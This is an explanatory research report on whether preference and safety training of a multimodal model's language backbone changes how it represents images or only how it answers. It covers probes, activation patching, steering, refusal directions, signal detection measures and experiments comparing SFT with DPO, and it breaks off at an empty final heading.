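# Does aligning the language side of a multimodal model change what it perceives or only what it says?

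## How a multimodal model turns an image into an answer

In this report, a multimodal model is a language model that accepts images as well as text and answers in text. Most of the well-documented ones combine two networks that were first trained separately. One is a vision encoder, which turns an image into a set of feature vectors (lists of numbers). The other is a large language model, called the language backbone, which processes the image features and the user's words together and generates the answer. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) notes that the backbone was often trained on text alone before developers added vision.

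Developers then train the model to follow instructions, give the kind of answers people prefer and refuse harmful requests, as an assistant should. Much of that training acts on the language backbone. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) write in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* that multimodal models typically inherit safety from the backbone, because unsafe multimodal examples are much harder to collect than unsafe text. If a model's answers about pictures change after such training, the training may have altered how the model represents a picture, or only how it turns that representation into words.

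### From pixels to image tokens

A user uploads a photograph of a knife beside half a lemon on a kitchen table and asks, "What is next to the lemon?"

The vision encoder first cuts the photograph into small square patches and arranges them in a sequence, as *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes for its own model. The patches then pass through layers where they exchange information, so the vector for a piece of the blade can include something about the handle. Many encoders are first trained to match pictures with captions. One of these is CLIP, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) used in the early open model LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. According to *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, CLIP's features miss fine visual detail. If the encoder is frozen, later training of the language backbone cannot recover information the encoder drops.

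Next comes the projector, a small network that maps the encoder's features into the input space of the language backbone. In LLaVA it is a single matrix:

$$H_v = W Z_v$$

Here $Z_v$ holds the encoder's features for the image, $W$ is the matrix that training adjusts, and $H_v$ is the resulting sequence of image tokens, vectors that are each the same length as the backbone's word embeddings (the vectors that stand for words at its input). Newer projectors do slightly more. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a two-layer network that compresses each block of 2 × 2 features into one image token, so a grid of 32 × 32 features would become 256 tokens.

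The image tokens then enter the backbone's input just as word embeddings do, which is how *A failure of Imagination* (2026) summarises the process for the earlier Qwen2.5-VL. The backbone receives 256 vectors, followed by the tokens of the user's question. The image is not converted into a caption first, so the word "knife" does not appear in the input.

Some models depart from this design. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three depths of its encoder, projects them separately and adds them to the backbone's first three layers, so the image enters more than once. Other models don't connect a vision encoder to a separate language model. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), a survey of such designs, describes Chameleon, which turns each image into codes from a fixed vocabulary of 8,192 and trains one network on both codes and words from the start. A model like that has no clearly separate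 language side, so the question of what language-side training does to it is less well defined.

### Inside the language backbone

The backbone is a transformer, a stack of layers that keeps one vector for every position in the input and revises it layer by layer. The vector at one position in one layer is a hidden state. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, give the update in a compact form, which leaves out details such as normalisation:

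$$\tilde{h}_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(h_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{h}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{h}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The index $i$ is the position and $l$ is the layer. Attn is attention, the step that moves information between positions. It weighs the hidden states at positions 1 to $i$ by their relevance to position $i$ and adds a mixture of them. MLP is a small network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the backbone converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one token, appends it to the input and runs again to produce the next, until the answer is complete.

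The subscript $1{:}i$ means that a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. If the photograph comes before the question, the hidden states at the 256 image positions are the same whether the user asks about the lemon or the tablecloth, and the question can only affect which of the information already there the model uses. If the question comes first, it can influence how the backbone processes the image. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) rely on that order in their experiments in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, though they note that several models require the image first. An instruction at the start of the context can influence the image positions in either case. A few hybrid models relax the rule and let the positions within an image attend to one another in both directions.

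### What each training stage updates

Training usually starts with an encoder and a language model that already work separately. A connecting stage makes the encoder's output usable by the backbone, and a long stretch of joint training on images and text often follows. Everything after that is post-training, which consists of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and then some form of training on preferences or rewards. At each stage, developers choose which weights to update and which to freeze. These choices vary considerably, even though the models share an architecture. The table's rows for Qwen2-VL and CogVLM are based on *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, and the other two are based on the developers' own papers.

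| Model | First stage | Later pretraining | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Projector only | None | Projector and backbone; encoder still frozen |
| Qwen2-VL | Encoder, with the backbone frozen | Encoder and backbone | Backbone only; encoder frozen again |
| CogVLM | Encoder frozen | Encoder frozen | Encoder unfrozen, at a tenth of the base learning rate |
| Qwen3-VL | Projector only | All parts | Includes a text-only step on the backbone |

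*SAIL-VL2 Technical Report* (2025) describes training the encoder and projector together while the language model stays frozen. Researchers who post-train an existing model often keep its visual parts frozen instead. *Read Before You Use* (2026) applies both SFT and reinforcement learning (training on rewards for the model's own answers) to two sizes of Qwen3-VL through small add-on weight matrices in the language backbone. *ASTERISM* (2026) trains three different models by reinforcement learning with the encoder and projector frozen. In contrast, *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2026) updates every parameter in post-training, so the encoder can change too.

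In *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026), a Qwen3-VL model with 8 billion parameters had nearly the same average benchmark score whether its encoder stayed frozen throughout training (68.63%) or was trainable in two of three stages (68.22%). *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes the wider evidence on freezing as mixed, though training the encoder helped greatly with that paper's own task of producing vectors for search and comparison. Question-answering scores are therefore weak evidence of which part of a model has changed.

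Developers also run post-training steps without images. The Kimi Team fine-tuned their model on text alone and found that this was enough to activate visual reasoning and the use of tools on images, while adding image examples at that stage made results on such tasks much worse. They think text was enough because earlier joint training on 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images had already tied the two together. But the fine-tuned model sometimes ignored the picture, so the team followed up with reinforcement learning on tasks that cannot be solved without looking at it. *Mage-VL* (2026) tried the same order, text-only fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning with images, and beat a pipeline with visual fine-tuning on 19 of 24 benchmarks. These results show that text alone can change what a model does with a picture, but they don't show whether it changes how the model represents the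 picture.

Alignment may change what a model perceives even when the encoder is frozen. Freezing the encoder and projector guarantees that the same photograph produces exactly the same image tokens, but the backbone transforms those tokens in every layer. Because the backbone's weights have changed, the hidden states at the image positions can differ from the first layer on.

### The two training objectives

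Much of the evidence on this subject compares SFT with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. Song, Yun and colleagues write the two objectives for images side by side. Training lowers these quantities:

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \pi_\theta(y^c \mid I, q)$$

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^c \mid I,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^c \mid I,q)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^r \mid I,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^r \mid I,q)}\right]\right)$$

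$I$ is the image, $q$ is the question, $y^c$ is the chosen answer (the one to imitate or prefer), and $y^r$ is the rejected answer. $\pi_\theta(y \mid I, q)$ is the probability that the model, with its current weights $\theta$, gives to the answer $y$ given $I$ and $q$. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each conditional on the ones before. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability under a reference model, normally a frozen copy from before DPO began. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training examples, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the comparison between the two answers counts.

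Suppose the chosen answer to the kitchen question is "a knife" and the rejected one is "a spoon". At the start the model and its reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If training makes "a knife" 2.7 times as likely and "a spoon" 2.7 times less likely, the bracket is roughly 2. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.60. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it also falls if "a spoon" becomes less likely and the probability of "a knife" doesn't change.

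Both losses score words conditioned on the image, and neither formula includes the model's hidden states. A model can therefore lower its loss by forming a better representation of the knife, by making better use of the one it already had, or even without using the image. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* reports that plain DPO on multimodal data may rely on language patterns and learn text-only preferences. This could happen if, for example, the chosen answers in a dataset tend to be more cautious than the rejected ones. A variant called mDPO counters this by making the preference depend on the image.

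### Two meanings of "alignment"

Papers on multimodal models use "alignment" for two unrelated things, sometimes a few pages apart. Liu and colleagues call their projector-only stage "feature alignment", meaning that the image features come to fit the backbone's word embeddings. The Qwen Team also calls its first stage "Vision-Language Alignment", but then describes post-training as aligning the model with human preferences. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a general introduction to the field, uses the word in both senses in its account of a single model.

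Matching image features to text features is better called connecting vision and language. Language-side alignment means training the language backbone in instruction following, preferences or refusal. A well-connected model can still be badly aligned if, for example, it describes the kitchen photograph perfectly but also helps with any harmful request that accompanies it.

### Ways of looking inside

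A probe is a small classifier or regression that learns to predict a known property from a model's hidden states. To build one for knives, a researcher would record the hidden states for many pictures, label each picture by whether it contains a knife, fit the classifier on some of them and test it on the rest. Song, Lepori and Pavlick used probes to test whether the hidden states for an object in a picture indicate that the prompt is about that object. Accuracy started near chance in the early layers and peaked in the middle and late ones. In a control where the prompt did not include the task, accuracy stayed at 50%, which makes the result convincing. However, a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

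Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information in a hidden state. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, for example the kitchen photograph and a copy with a spoon in place of the knife, and replaces one hidden state in the spoon run with its counterpart from the knife run. If the answer changes to "a knife", the state at that place influences the answer. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) uses a closely related method to compare similar wordings of a request, some refused and some not. Restoring the internal difference between the runs brought refusal back in 12 of 13 selected cases.

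Steering means adding a chosen direction $v$ to the hidden states with strength $\alpha$, so that $h' = h + \alpha v$, and observing how the model's behaviour changes. Song, Lepori and Pavlick extracted a direction that marks an object as the one the prompt is about. When the model is asked how many green shapes are in a picture that contains one, adding this direction at the positions of a blue cross can change the answer from 1 to 2. Random vectors of the same length worked less well.

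The refusal direction is a particular vector of this kind, and researchers find it by a difference of means:

$$d^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R} h^{(l)}(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h^{(l)}(x)$$

In D'Incà and colleagues' definition of the refusal direction, $R$ is a set of requests that the model refused, $A$ is a set that it answered, and $h^{(l)}(x)$ is the hidden state at layer $l$ near the end of request $x$, just before the answer begins. Arditi and colleagues, who identified the direction in 13 open text-only chat models, averaged over harmful and harmless instructions instead, which is nearly equivalent in a model that refuses the harmful ones. When they added the direction to the hidden states, a model refused even to list the health benefits of yoga. Refusal probably involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed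 a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found that they were distinct, with the safety-related ones closer to each other than to those for other refusals, such as refusals over a missing capability.

### The question, on one photograph

Suppose a model answers "a knife" before language-side alignment, and "I can't help with that" or "a spoon" afterwards, given the same photograph and question. If the encoder and projector stayed frozen, the 256 image tokens are identical in both cases, so the change must be in the backbone. The retrained layers may no longer form hidden states that distinguish knives from spoons. Or the states at the image positions may distinguish them as well as before, but the positions that produce the answer no longer receive that information, or receive it and still produce a refusal. If the encoder was also trained, the image tokens may have changed as well.

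If an aligned model fails to mention a knife in a picture, its representation of the picture may have changed so that it can no longer distinguish pictures with knives from those without. Or it may only have become less likely to say "knife". One wrong answer can't show which of these happened. Finding out takes probes and interventions on the hidden states, and many pictures with and without knives.

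## What would count as a change in perception

A multimodal model has no single point where perception ends and text generation begins. If training changes its answers about a photograph, the change can start in any of four places, listed here in the order that image information reaches them.

| Place | What it contains | Can it change for a given image if the encoder and projector are frozen? |
|---|---|---|
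| Encoder features | The vision encoder's vectors for the picture, which the projector turns into image tokens | No |
| Hidden states at image positions | The backbone's reworking of the image tokens, layer by layer | Yes |
| Hidden states at question and answer positions | What the backbone has drawn from the image positions for this question | Yes |
| Output | The probabilities of the possible answers, and the answer itself | Yes |

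If alignment changes the encoder features or the states at the image positions, it changes how the model represents the picture. If it changes only the states at the question and answer positions, it changes the readout, which is how the model uses that representation. The output can also change while everything before it stays the same. For example, adding a constant to the score of the word "no" makes a model answer "no" more often.

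Training changes a model's perception if it changes which pictures the hidden states distinguish, or whether later layers can use the distinction. A change in the hidden states alone isn't enough, because almost any training causes one, and a set of vectors can rotate or stretch and still separate dogs from cats. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) applied two suitable tests to text-only language models. The first fits a new probe on each version of a model to check whether the information is still there. The second fits a probe on the version before post-training and applies it unchanged to the version after, to check whether the information still has the same form. If the new probe succeeds where the old one fails, training has recoded the information without removing it.

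### What frozen weights guarantee

Some answers follow from the design alone. For an image $I$, write

$$T = P(E(I)), \qquad h^{(l)}_{\text{image}} = f^{(l)}_{\theta}(C, T)$$

where $E$ is the encoder, $P$ the projector, $T$ the image tokens, $C$ any text before the image and $f^{(l)}_\theta$ the backbone's computation up to layer $l$ with weights $\theta$. Freezing the encoder and projector fixes $T$, so training can change $h^{(l)}_{\text{image}}$ only through $\theta$.

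Two photographs with identical image tokens must therefore produce identical answer probabilities, and training the backbone cannot change that. *Before the Choice* (2026) makes the more general point that a deterministic model's hidden states contain no information absent from its complete input. Processing can only reorganise that information, make it easier to use, or lose it.

The backbone does a lot of such reorganising. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that language models refine visual information in their earlier layers and lose some of it in later ones. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) reports that after researchers removed image tokens, fine-tuning could partly redistribute the visual information and restore performance. Recovery was slow and limited when they had removed many tokens.

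If training changes only the layers above layer 20, the image-position states up to layer 20 can't change. The image-position states after the last layer can't affect the answer, because no attention step remains to carry their information to the answer position. A difference found only there would be a change in representation that doesn't affect behaviour.

Once gradients (the signals that tell training how to adjust each weight) reach the encoder, none of this holds, and the features may get better, worse or hardly change. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* found that even the best visual information in the backbone was poorer than that in the equivalent encoder without multimodal fine-tuning. By contrast, training the encoder improved *EmbeddingGemma 2*. Its developers started both the frozen and the trainable run from a checkpoint that had received only text fine-tuning,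 so no earlier stage could have updated the encoder. Without that precaution, an encoder described as frozen may already have changed in an earlier stage. Running the same photographs through both encoders and comparing the features is a direct check that takes little compute.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Most evidence starts with a model's answers. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, distinguishes two reasons why a judge's answers change. The judge may have become better at telling two kinds of input apart, or more willing to give one of the answers.

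Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives an example from memory research. One person recognises 84% of the faces on a list and correctly rejects 84% of new faces. Another recognises 98% but correctly rejects only 50% of the new ones. Under the theory's assumptions, their memories are equally good, but the second person is more willing to call a face familiar. Their average scores still differ, at 84% and 74%, which makes the first person's memory seem better.

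The theory assumes that every input gives the judge some amount of evidence, which varies from case to case. For the question "Is there a dog?", pictures with dogs produce more evidence on average than pictures without, and each group forms a bell curve. The judge answers "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Let $H$ be the hit rate, the share of dog pictures that get a "yes", and $F$ the false-alarm rate, the share of dogless pictures that get one. Then

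$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative $c$ means a bias toward answering "yes".

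Take an invented model, tested on equal numbers of pictures with and without dogs, and two invented training runs.

| | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 30% | 80% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| After training A | 80% | 15% | 82.5% | 1.88 | +0.10 |
| After training B | 95% | 15% | 90% | 2.68 | −0.30 |

In the first row, $z(0.90)$ is 1.28 and $z(0.30)$ is −0.52, which gives $d' = 1.81$ before rounding. Training A halves the false alarms, so a claim that it halved hallucinated dogs would be true. But the model now misses twice as many real dogs, and its sensitivity has barely changed. Shifting the original model's threshold to the midpoint would have raised its accuracy to about 81.7% with no gain in sensitivity, so most of A's improvement comes from a shift in criterion. No threshold would take the original model above 81.7%, so Training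 B's 90% accuracy requires better separation of the two kinds of picture.

Real results can look like training A. *CAST* (2026) presents a method that reduces hallucinated objects by steering the model's attention, and gives full counts for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about objects in pictures. On one part of POPE, with 1,500 questions about objects that were present and 1,500 about objects that were absent, wrong "yes" answers fell from 274 to 120 while missed objects rose from 140 to 223. These counts give a $d'$ that rose from 2.23 to 2.45 and a $c$ that rose from −0.21 to +0.18. The method moved the criterion and also improved sensitivity somewhat, and either change could be described as "fewer hallucinations".

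*System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) notes that models commonly lean toward "yes" in yes/no tasks about images. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) reports an extreme case. It tested models on well-known visual illusions and on copies edited so that the illusion no longer held. The models' near-perfect scores on the originals would, on their own, have suggested excellent vision, but the models scored well below chance on the edited copies.

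If a model always answers "yes", both rates are 100% and $z$ is infinite. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) handles this by adding 0.5 to each count of "yes" answers and 1 to each total. With 100 pictures of each kind, an always-yes model then gets a $d'$ of 0, because its answers don't distinguish the two kinds, and a $c$ of about −2.6, which reflects its strong bias toward "yes".

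### Why these numbers don't locate the change

A change in $c$ can come from perception as well as from speech, so $d'$ and $c$ do not separate the two, as Witt, Taylor and colleagues show in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*. They simulated observers viewing the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer or shorter depending on the direction of the arrow tails at its ends. The observers judged whether lines of 5 or 7 cm were long, always using the same internal threshold of 6 cm. The tails changed only the perceived length, by 13% in either direction. This changed $c$ but not $d'$, because the tails shifted both bell curves together relative to the fixed threshold. When the researchers simulated a change in the threshold instead, they got similar numbers.

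Witt and colleagues allow an exception for tasks where the signal is truly present or absent. In those tasks, a perceptual bias should shift only the curve for the signal, so it appears in $d'$. "Is there a dog?" doesn't fit this exception, because a photograph without a dog still shows something, which may be a fox or a fur coat. If training made the backbone represent every furry thing as more dog-like, both curves would shift, $c$ would fall and $d'$ could stay the same. The model's representation of pictures would have changed, but from the answers alone it would look like a change in how readily the model says "dog".

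A vision-language experiment gives some support to this worry. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) used Qwen2.5-VL-7B to judge from photographs whether buildings were unsafe after earthquakes. The model flagged 27% of the unsafe buildings and none of the others. Adding a direction associated with fear to its hidden states raised the first figure to 75.7%. The criterion fell by 1.515 and sensitivity by 0.493. (The change in sensitivity is imprecise because the test had only 28 buildings that weren't unsafe. The reported values imply that false alarms among them rose from none to about ten.) The system worked in two stages, perception and then reasoning, and steering at the perception stage alone produced 94.4% of the effect, so the large shift in criterion came mostly from intervening before the final judgement.

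A change in $d'$ is just as hard to locate within the model. Training B's gain could come from encoder features that separate dogs from foxes better, from a backbone that amplifies a weak difference at the image positions, or from attention that selects the right part of the picture when the question arrives, with the picture's representation unchanged. All three produce the same hits and false alarms. Laubrock's text experiments include a real case of the last kind, in which the sensitivity of answers fell while probe results at the positions of the judged text changed little.

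### Does the theory fit language models?

Psychologists developed these measures for people, and it isn't obvious that they suit a network that assigns probabilities to words. If they do, a manipulation expected to affect only the readiness to answer "yes" should change $c$ but not $d'$. Three studies from 2026 tested this in text models.

Laubrock asked models whether texts were written by a human or an AI, and told them in the prompt that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. The response criterion, $c$, shifted in 48 of 72 comparisons, always in the expected direction. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either percentage, so $c$ could hardly change. Sensitivity, $d'$, changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, and changed reliably in 28 of the 72. In the 14 comparisons where neither prompt led the model to give nearly every text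 the same answer, $c$ shifted reliably every time and $d'$ in only three. Changing the order of the two answer options also shifted $c$ by 0.78 on average and $d'$ by 0.16.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, moved the criterion through training. They asked models whether using a tool is wise in a given situation, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room, and used a rule to score how strongly each situation favours the tool, from −3 to +3. They steered four models toward acting and then trained unsteered copies to imitate the steered ones. In Qwen3-8B, the criterion, meaning the score at which the model was as likely to answer "yes" as "no", fell from +2.33 to −2.11. Sensitivity, measured as the slope of the "yes" rate against the score, did not change significantly (0.47 to 0.55). Training on correct answers instead raised the slope to 1.09 and moved the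 criterion close to zero. This is good evidence that criterion and sensitivity can move separately, although a stricter test could rule out a meaningful change in sensitivity for only two of the four models.

The least favourable results come from Cacioli (2026). *LLMs as Signal Detectors* measured how well the probabilities three models gave their trivia answers separated correct answers from incorrect ones. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, changed sensitivity when it should have shifted only the criterion, partly because a different temperature produces different answers. Cautious instructions moved the criterion by at most 0.11 and also lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. The bell curves for correct and incorrect answers had unequal widths, especially in instruction-tuned models, although the simple formula for $d'$ assumes equal widths.

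Signal detection theory therefore separates bias from sensitivity in language models only approximately, and only for some manipulations. A change of wording can shift $d'$ by about 0.1 or 0.15, so training A's gain of 0.07 would not be evidence of higher sensitivity without repeated tests. Comparisons should use identical prompts before and after training, with both orders of the answer options.

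When the answer probabilities are available, sensitivity can be measured without depending on the threshold or assuming equal widths. Each picture's score is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", and the measure is how often a randomly chosen dog picture scores higher than a randomly chosen dogless one. This is the area under the curve (AUC), and 0.5 is chance. Laubrock converts it to $d'$ with $d' = \sqrt{2}\,z(\mathrm{AUC})$. A bias toward one answer can't push the AUC below chance, so if it is below chance, the model must be treating features of one class as signs of the other.

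The effect of a question's wording should be checked separately. Dong and colleagues also asked reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant acting. In four of 16 models, the apparent reluctance to act was mostly a preference for the word "no". A test of images could check for this preference by pairing "Is there a dog?" with "Is this picture free of dogs?"

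### What probes and interventions can miss

A probe may detect information that the model doesn't use. *Before the Choice* cites 2021 work by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes reached high accuracy on properties the model did not need for its task.

A powerful probe may also learn the task itself instead of reading out what the model already represents. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe on a task with random labels, which a probe can learn only by memorising. They call the real accuracy minus the control accuracy the probe's selectivity. According to Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, linear probes tend to have high selectivity and nonlinear probes low selectivity. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) shows why the control is needed. Nonlinear probes for object colour placed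 the right answer among their ten best guesses at least 82% of the time in six models. This is weak evidence that the models represent colour, because there were only about eight colours and the control probes did as well or better.

A failed probe isn't conclusive either, because the information may be in a form the probe can't read. In the same paper, a nonlinear probe recovered information about word categories that the model's output matrix couldn't read. The probe's accuracy was at least 93%, compared with at most 20% for the control.

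Simple baselines catch other errors. In Laubrock's study, a classifier that used only word frequencies separated short human and AI messages with a $d'$ of 1.73, better than the median of 1.35 for probes on hidden states. The probes had detected a real difference, but it was already visible in the words themselves. For images, one baseline is to ask every question without the picture, since object names alone may predict many answers. Another is a probe on the raw image tokens, which shows how much the backbone's processing adds.

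The test pictures should also come from a different source than the training pictures. When Laubrock applied a probe trained on newspaper texts to chat messages, the probe ranked them the wrong way round, with a median $d'$ of about −0.5. A dog probe trained on photographs from parks might have learned to detect grass instead of dogs. *DO-Bench* (2026) controls for surroundings by building ten test cases from each scene, with questions about an unusual object that is there and a typical object that the researchers have removed. If the model reports the removed object, expectation is a likely cause. If it reports the unusual object in a close crop but not in the full picture, the cause is probably weak visual evidence.

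Only interventions can show that the model uses the information, but their results can also be misleading. Steering may fail because the direction is poor, the layer is wrong or the strength is too low, so a failure doesn't show that the model doesn't use the property. A success needs controls, because a large enough push in any direction disturbs a model. Dong and colleagues steered 16 models, and 11 moved significantly toward acting. Only four of those 11 passed two further checks. The chosen direction had to have a larger effect than random directions of the same length, and the effect had to remain after known directions, such as refusal, were removed.

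Replacing hidden states is more specific, since a researcher can exchange only the states at the image positions between the versions before and after training. But the image states may still matter even if the answers don't change. By the middle layers, attention has already copied information from the image states to the question positions, and an exchange at that depth comes too late to change that information. A researcher therefore has to repeat the exchange from the earliest layers up, in both directions, before a null result is much evidence of where the change occurred.

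## Preference training of the whole model and its effect on the vision encoder

If developers leave the vision encoder trainable, a loss computed only on text can change how the model processes images. Song and colleagues give the most detailed evidence on whether this happens. They compared SFT with DPO while updating every weight in the model, then removed the vision encoders and tested them separately.

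### How a loss on words reaches the encoder

Let $\psi$ be the encoder's weights, $T$ the image tokens and $L$ the loss. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \psi} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial T}\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial \psi}$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to the vision encoder's weights is the product of two factors. The first is how much a small change in the image tokens would change the loss, which training computes by backpropagating through the whole backbone. The second is how the image tokens depend on the encoder's weights. Unless the encoder is frozen, training uses this gradient to shift its weights toward producing image tokens that make the preferred words more likely.

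DPO and SFT send the encoder different signals. For one training example, the DPO gradient is

$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,w\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^c \mid I,q) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^r \mid I,q)\big]$$

where $w$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the model comes to favour the chosen answer more strongly. One of Song and colleagues' examples asks whether a window has curtains. Both answers begin by saying that it does, then one describes the curtains as floral and the other as white. The shared opening words have identical gradients, which cancel in the bracket, so the signal comes only from the part where the answers differ. SFT has no rejected answer to subtract, and every word of the chosen answer contributes.

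Song and colleagues mapped gradient size across the encoder's features and found a matching difference between DPO and SFT. DPO's large gradients fell mainly on the part of the image the question was about, while SFT's were scattered. When the model was asked to describe the whole image, both methods' gradients spread across all of it. These maps come from a few selected images, about 20 steps into training on a single example, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how large its effect is.

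### SFT and DPO on the same 20,000 items

The researchers built their models from Qwen2.5 backbones with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and four SigLIP2 encoders with 86 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained the projector alone on 558,000 image-caption pairs, then the whole model on 3.2 million examples of captioning, dialogue and question answering. They then trained one copy of the resulting model with SFT and another with DPO on the same 20,000 items.

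They tested the trained models on 16 benchmarks of four types. The table shows DPO's lead over SFT in percentage points for two of the models, calculated from their full results.

| Backbone and encoder | General | Charts and text in images | Vision-centric | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, SigLIP2-L/16 | +0.6 | +4.2 | +2.4 | +0.3 |
| 7B, SigLIP2-So/16 | +2.2 | +3.1 | +4.2 | +1.2 |

DPO's lead is largest on tasks that require looking closely at the image, such as reading a chart or judging which object is nearer. Song and colleagues took this as a sign that preference training affects visual processing as well as language. The evidence for that is weak, because ChartQA alone accounted for about 60% of DPO's lead on charts and text in the smaller model.

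A similar pattern appears in LLaVA-RLHF, a public model trained by reinforcement learning from human preferences with its encoder frozen. Song and colleagues found that it beat an SFT version by 3.2 points on charts and text, and by 0.4 to 1.3 points on the other three types. The comparison is confounded because the training used a larger model to score answers, but a change in the encoder can't explain the result.

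The DPO and SFT backbones also differed in ways unrelated to vision. On MMLU, a text-only exam, the 1.5B model scored 46.8% after DPO and 34.7% after SFT, a wider gap than any in the table.

On POPE, the test of yes/no questions about objects, the reported precision and recall imply a $d'$ of 2.52 after DPO and 2.16 after SFT in the 0.5B model. In the 1.5B model, the values were 2.52 and 2.42, a difference that prompt wording alone could produce. Even the larger difference can't show whether the encoder or the backbone improved.

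### Testing the encoders without the language model

Song and colleagues removed the backbone and trained a linear classifier to recognise ImageNet categories, such as breeds of dog, from the image tokens. The classifier did better with tokens from DPO models than with tokens from SFT models, by 1.83 points for SigLIP2-So/16 trained with a 3B backbone and 1.96 points for SigLIP2-L/16 trained with a 1.5B backbone. DPO also led when the classifier used the encoder's features from before the projector, so the projector alone doesn't account for the difference.

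The size of the language model made a bigger difference. After DPO, SigLIP2-So/16 scored 4.4 points higher when trained with a 7B language model than with a 0.5B one. The paper suggests that larger language models send more informative gradients to the encoder. But each encoder had already trained with its language model on the 3.2 million earlier examples, so much of this gap may have existed before DPO.

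In a second test, a small network labeled what each patch of a picture shows. DPO beat SFT with all six encoders tested, averaged over six random seeds. Its lead was 1.08 points for a version of CLIP.

The advantage extends beyond DPO to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO and another with SFT, for 1,500 steps each. The GRPO model's encoder scored 53.94% on ImageNet, compared with 52.01% for the SFT model's, and led by 1.83 points on patch labelling.

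The differences are small but consistent. They show that the choice of objective for training a model's text output can change the features its vision encoder produces, if gradients reach the encoder.

### Better than before, or only better than SFT?

All of these encoder results compare DPO or GRPO with SFT. The paper gives no ImageNet or patch-labelling score for the encoder just before post-training, so DPO may have improved the encoder, SFT may have damaged it, or both may have happened.

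Damage from SFT is plausible. When the researchers raised the share of post-training items in an unfamiliar style from 0 to 80%, the SFT model's benchmark average fell from 62.2% to 53.2%, while the DPO model's average stayed stable. But the ImageNet accuracy of DPO-trained encoders rose with the amount of preference data, while that of SFT-trained encoders did not, which suggests that DPO itself makes some improvement.

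One experiment does include the original encoder. Song and colleagues took SigLIP2-So/16 out of its trained model, froze it and attached it to a fresh Qwen2.5-1.5B. They then trained the new model on 737,000 examples. They call this recipe PIVOT when the encoder's earlier training ended with DPO.

| Encoder given to the new model | Average over 16 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Original SigLIP2-So/16 | 52.4% |
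| After joint training and SFT | 54.6% |
| After joint training and DPO (PIVOT) | 55.6% |

Joint training with a language model clearly made the vision encoder more useful to another language model. Both trained versions had been through the 3-million-example stage as well as the 20,000 post-training items, so the 3.2-point gain over the original can't be credited to DPO. The 1-point difference between the trained versions is again a comparison of DPO with SFT.

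It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the encoder. The new models reused the first layer of the trained projector. In a test without that layer, the paper lists an average of 52.4% for the PIVOT encoder, the same as for the original encoder. The scores by task type also match the original encoder's, but in a different order, so this may be a copying error. If the scores are correct, the gain depended on the reused layer. When the researchers trained every weight in the new model, PIVOT's lead over the original encoder shrank to 0.7 points.

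### What the preference pairs reward

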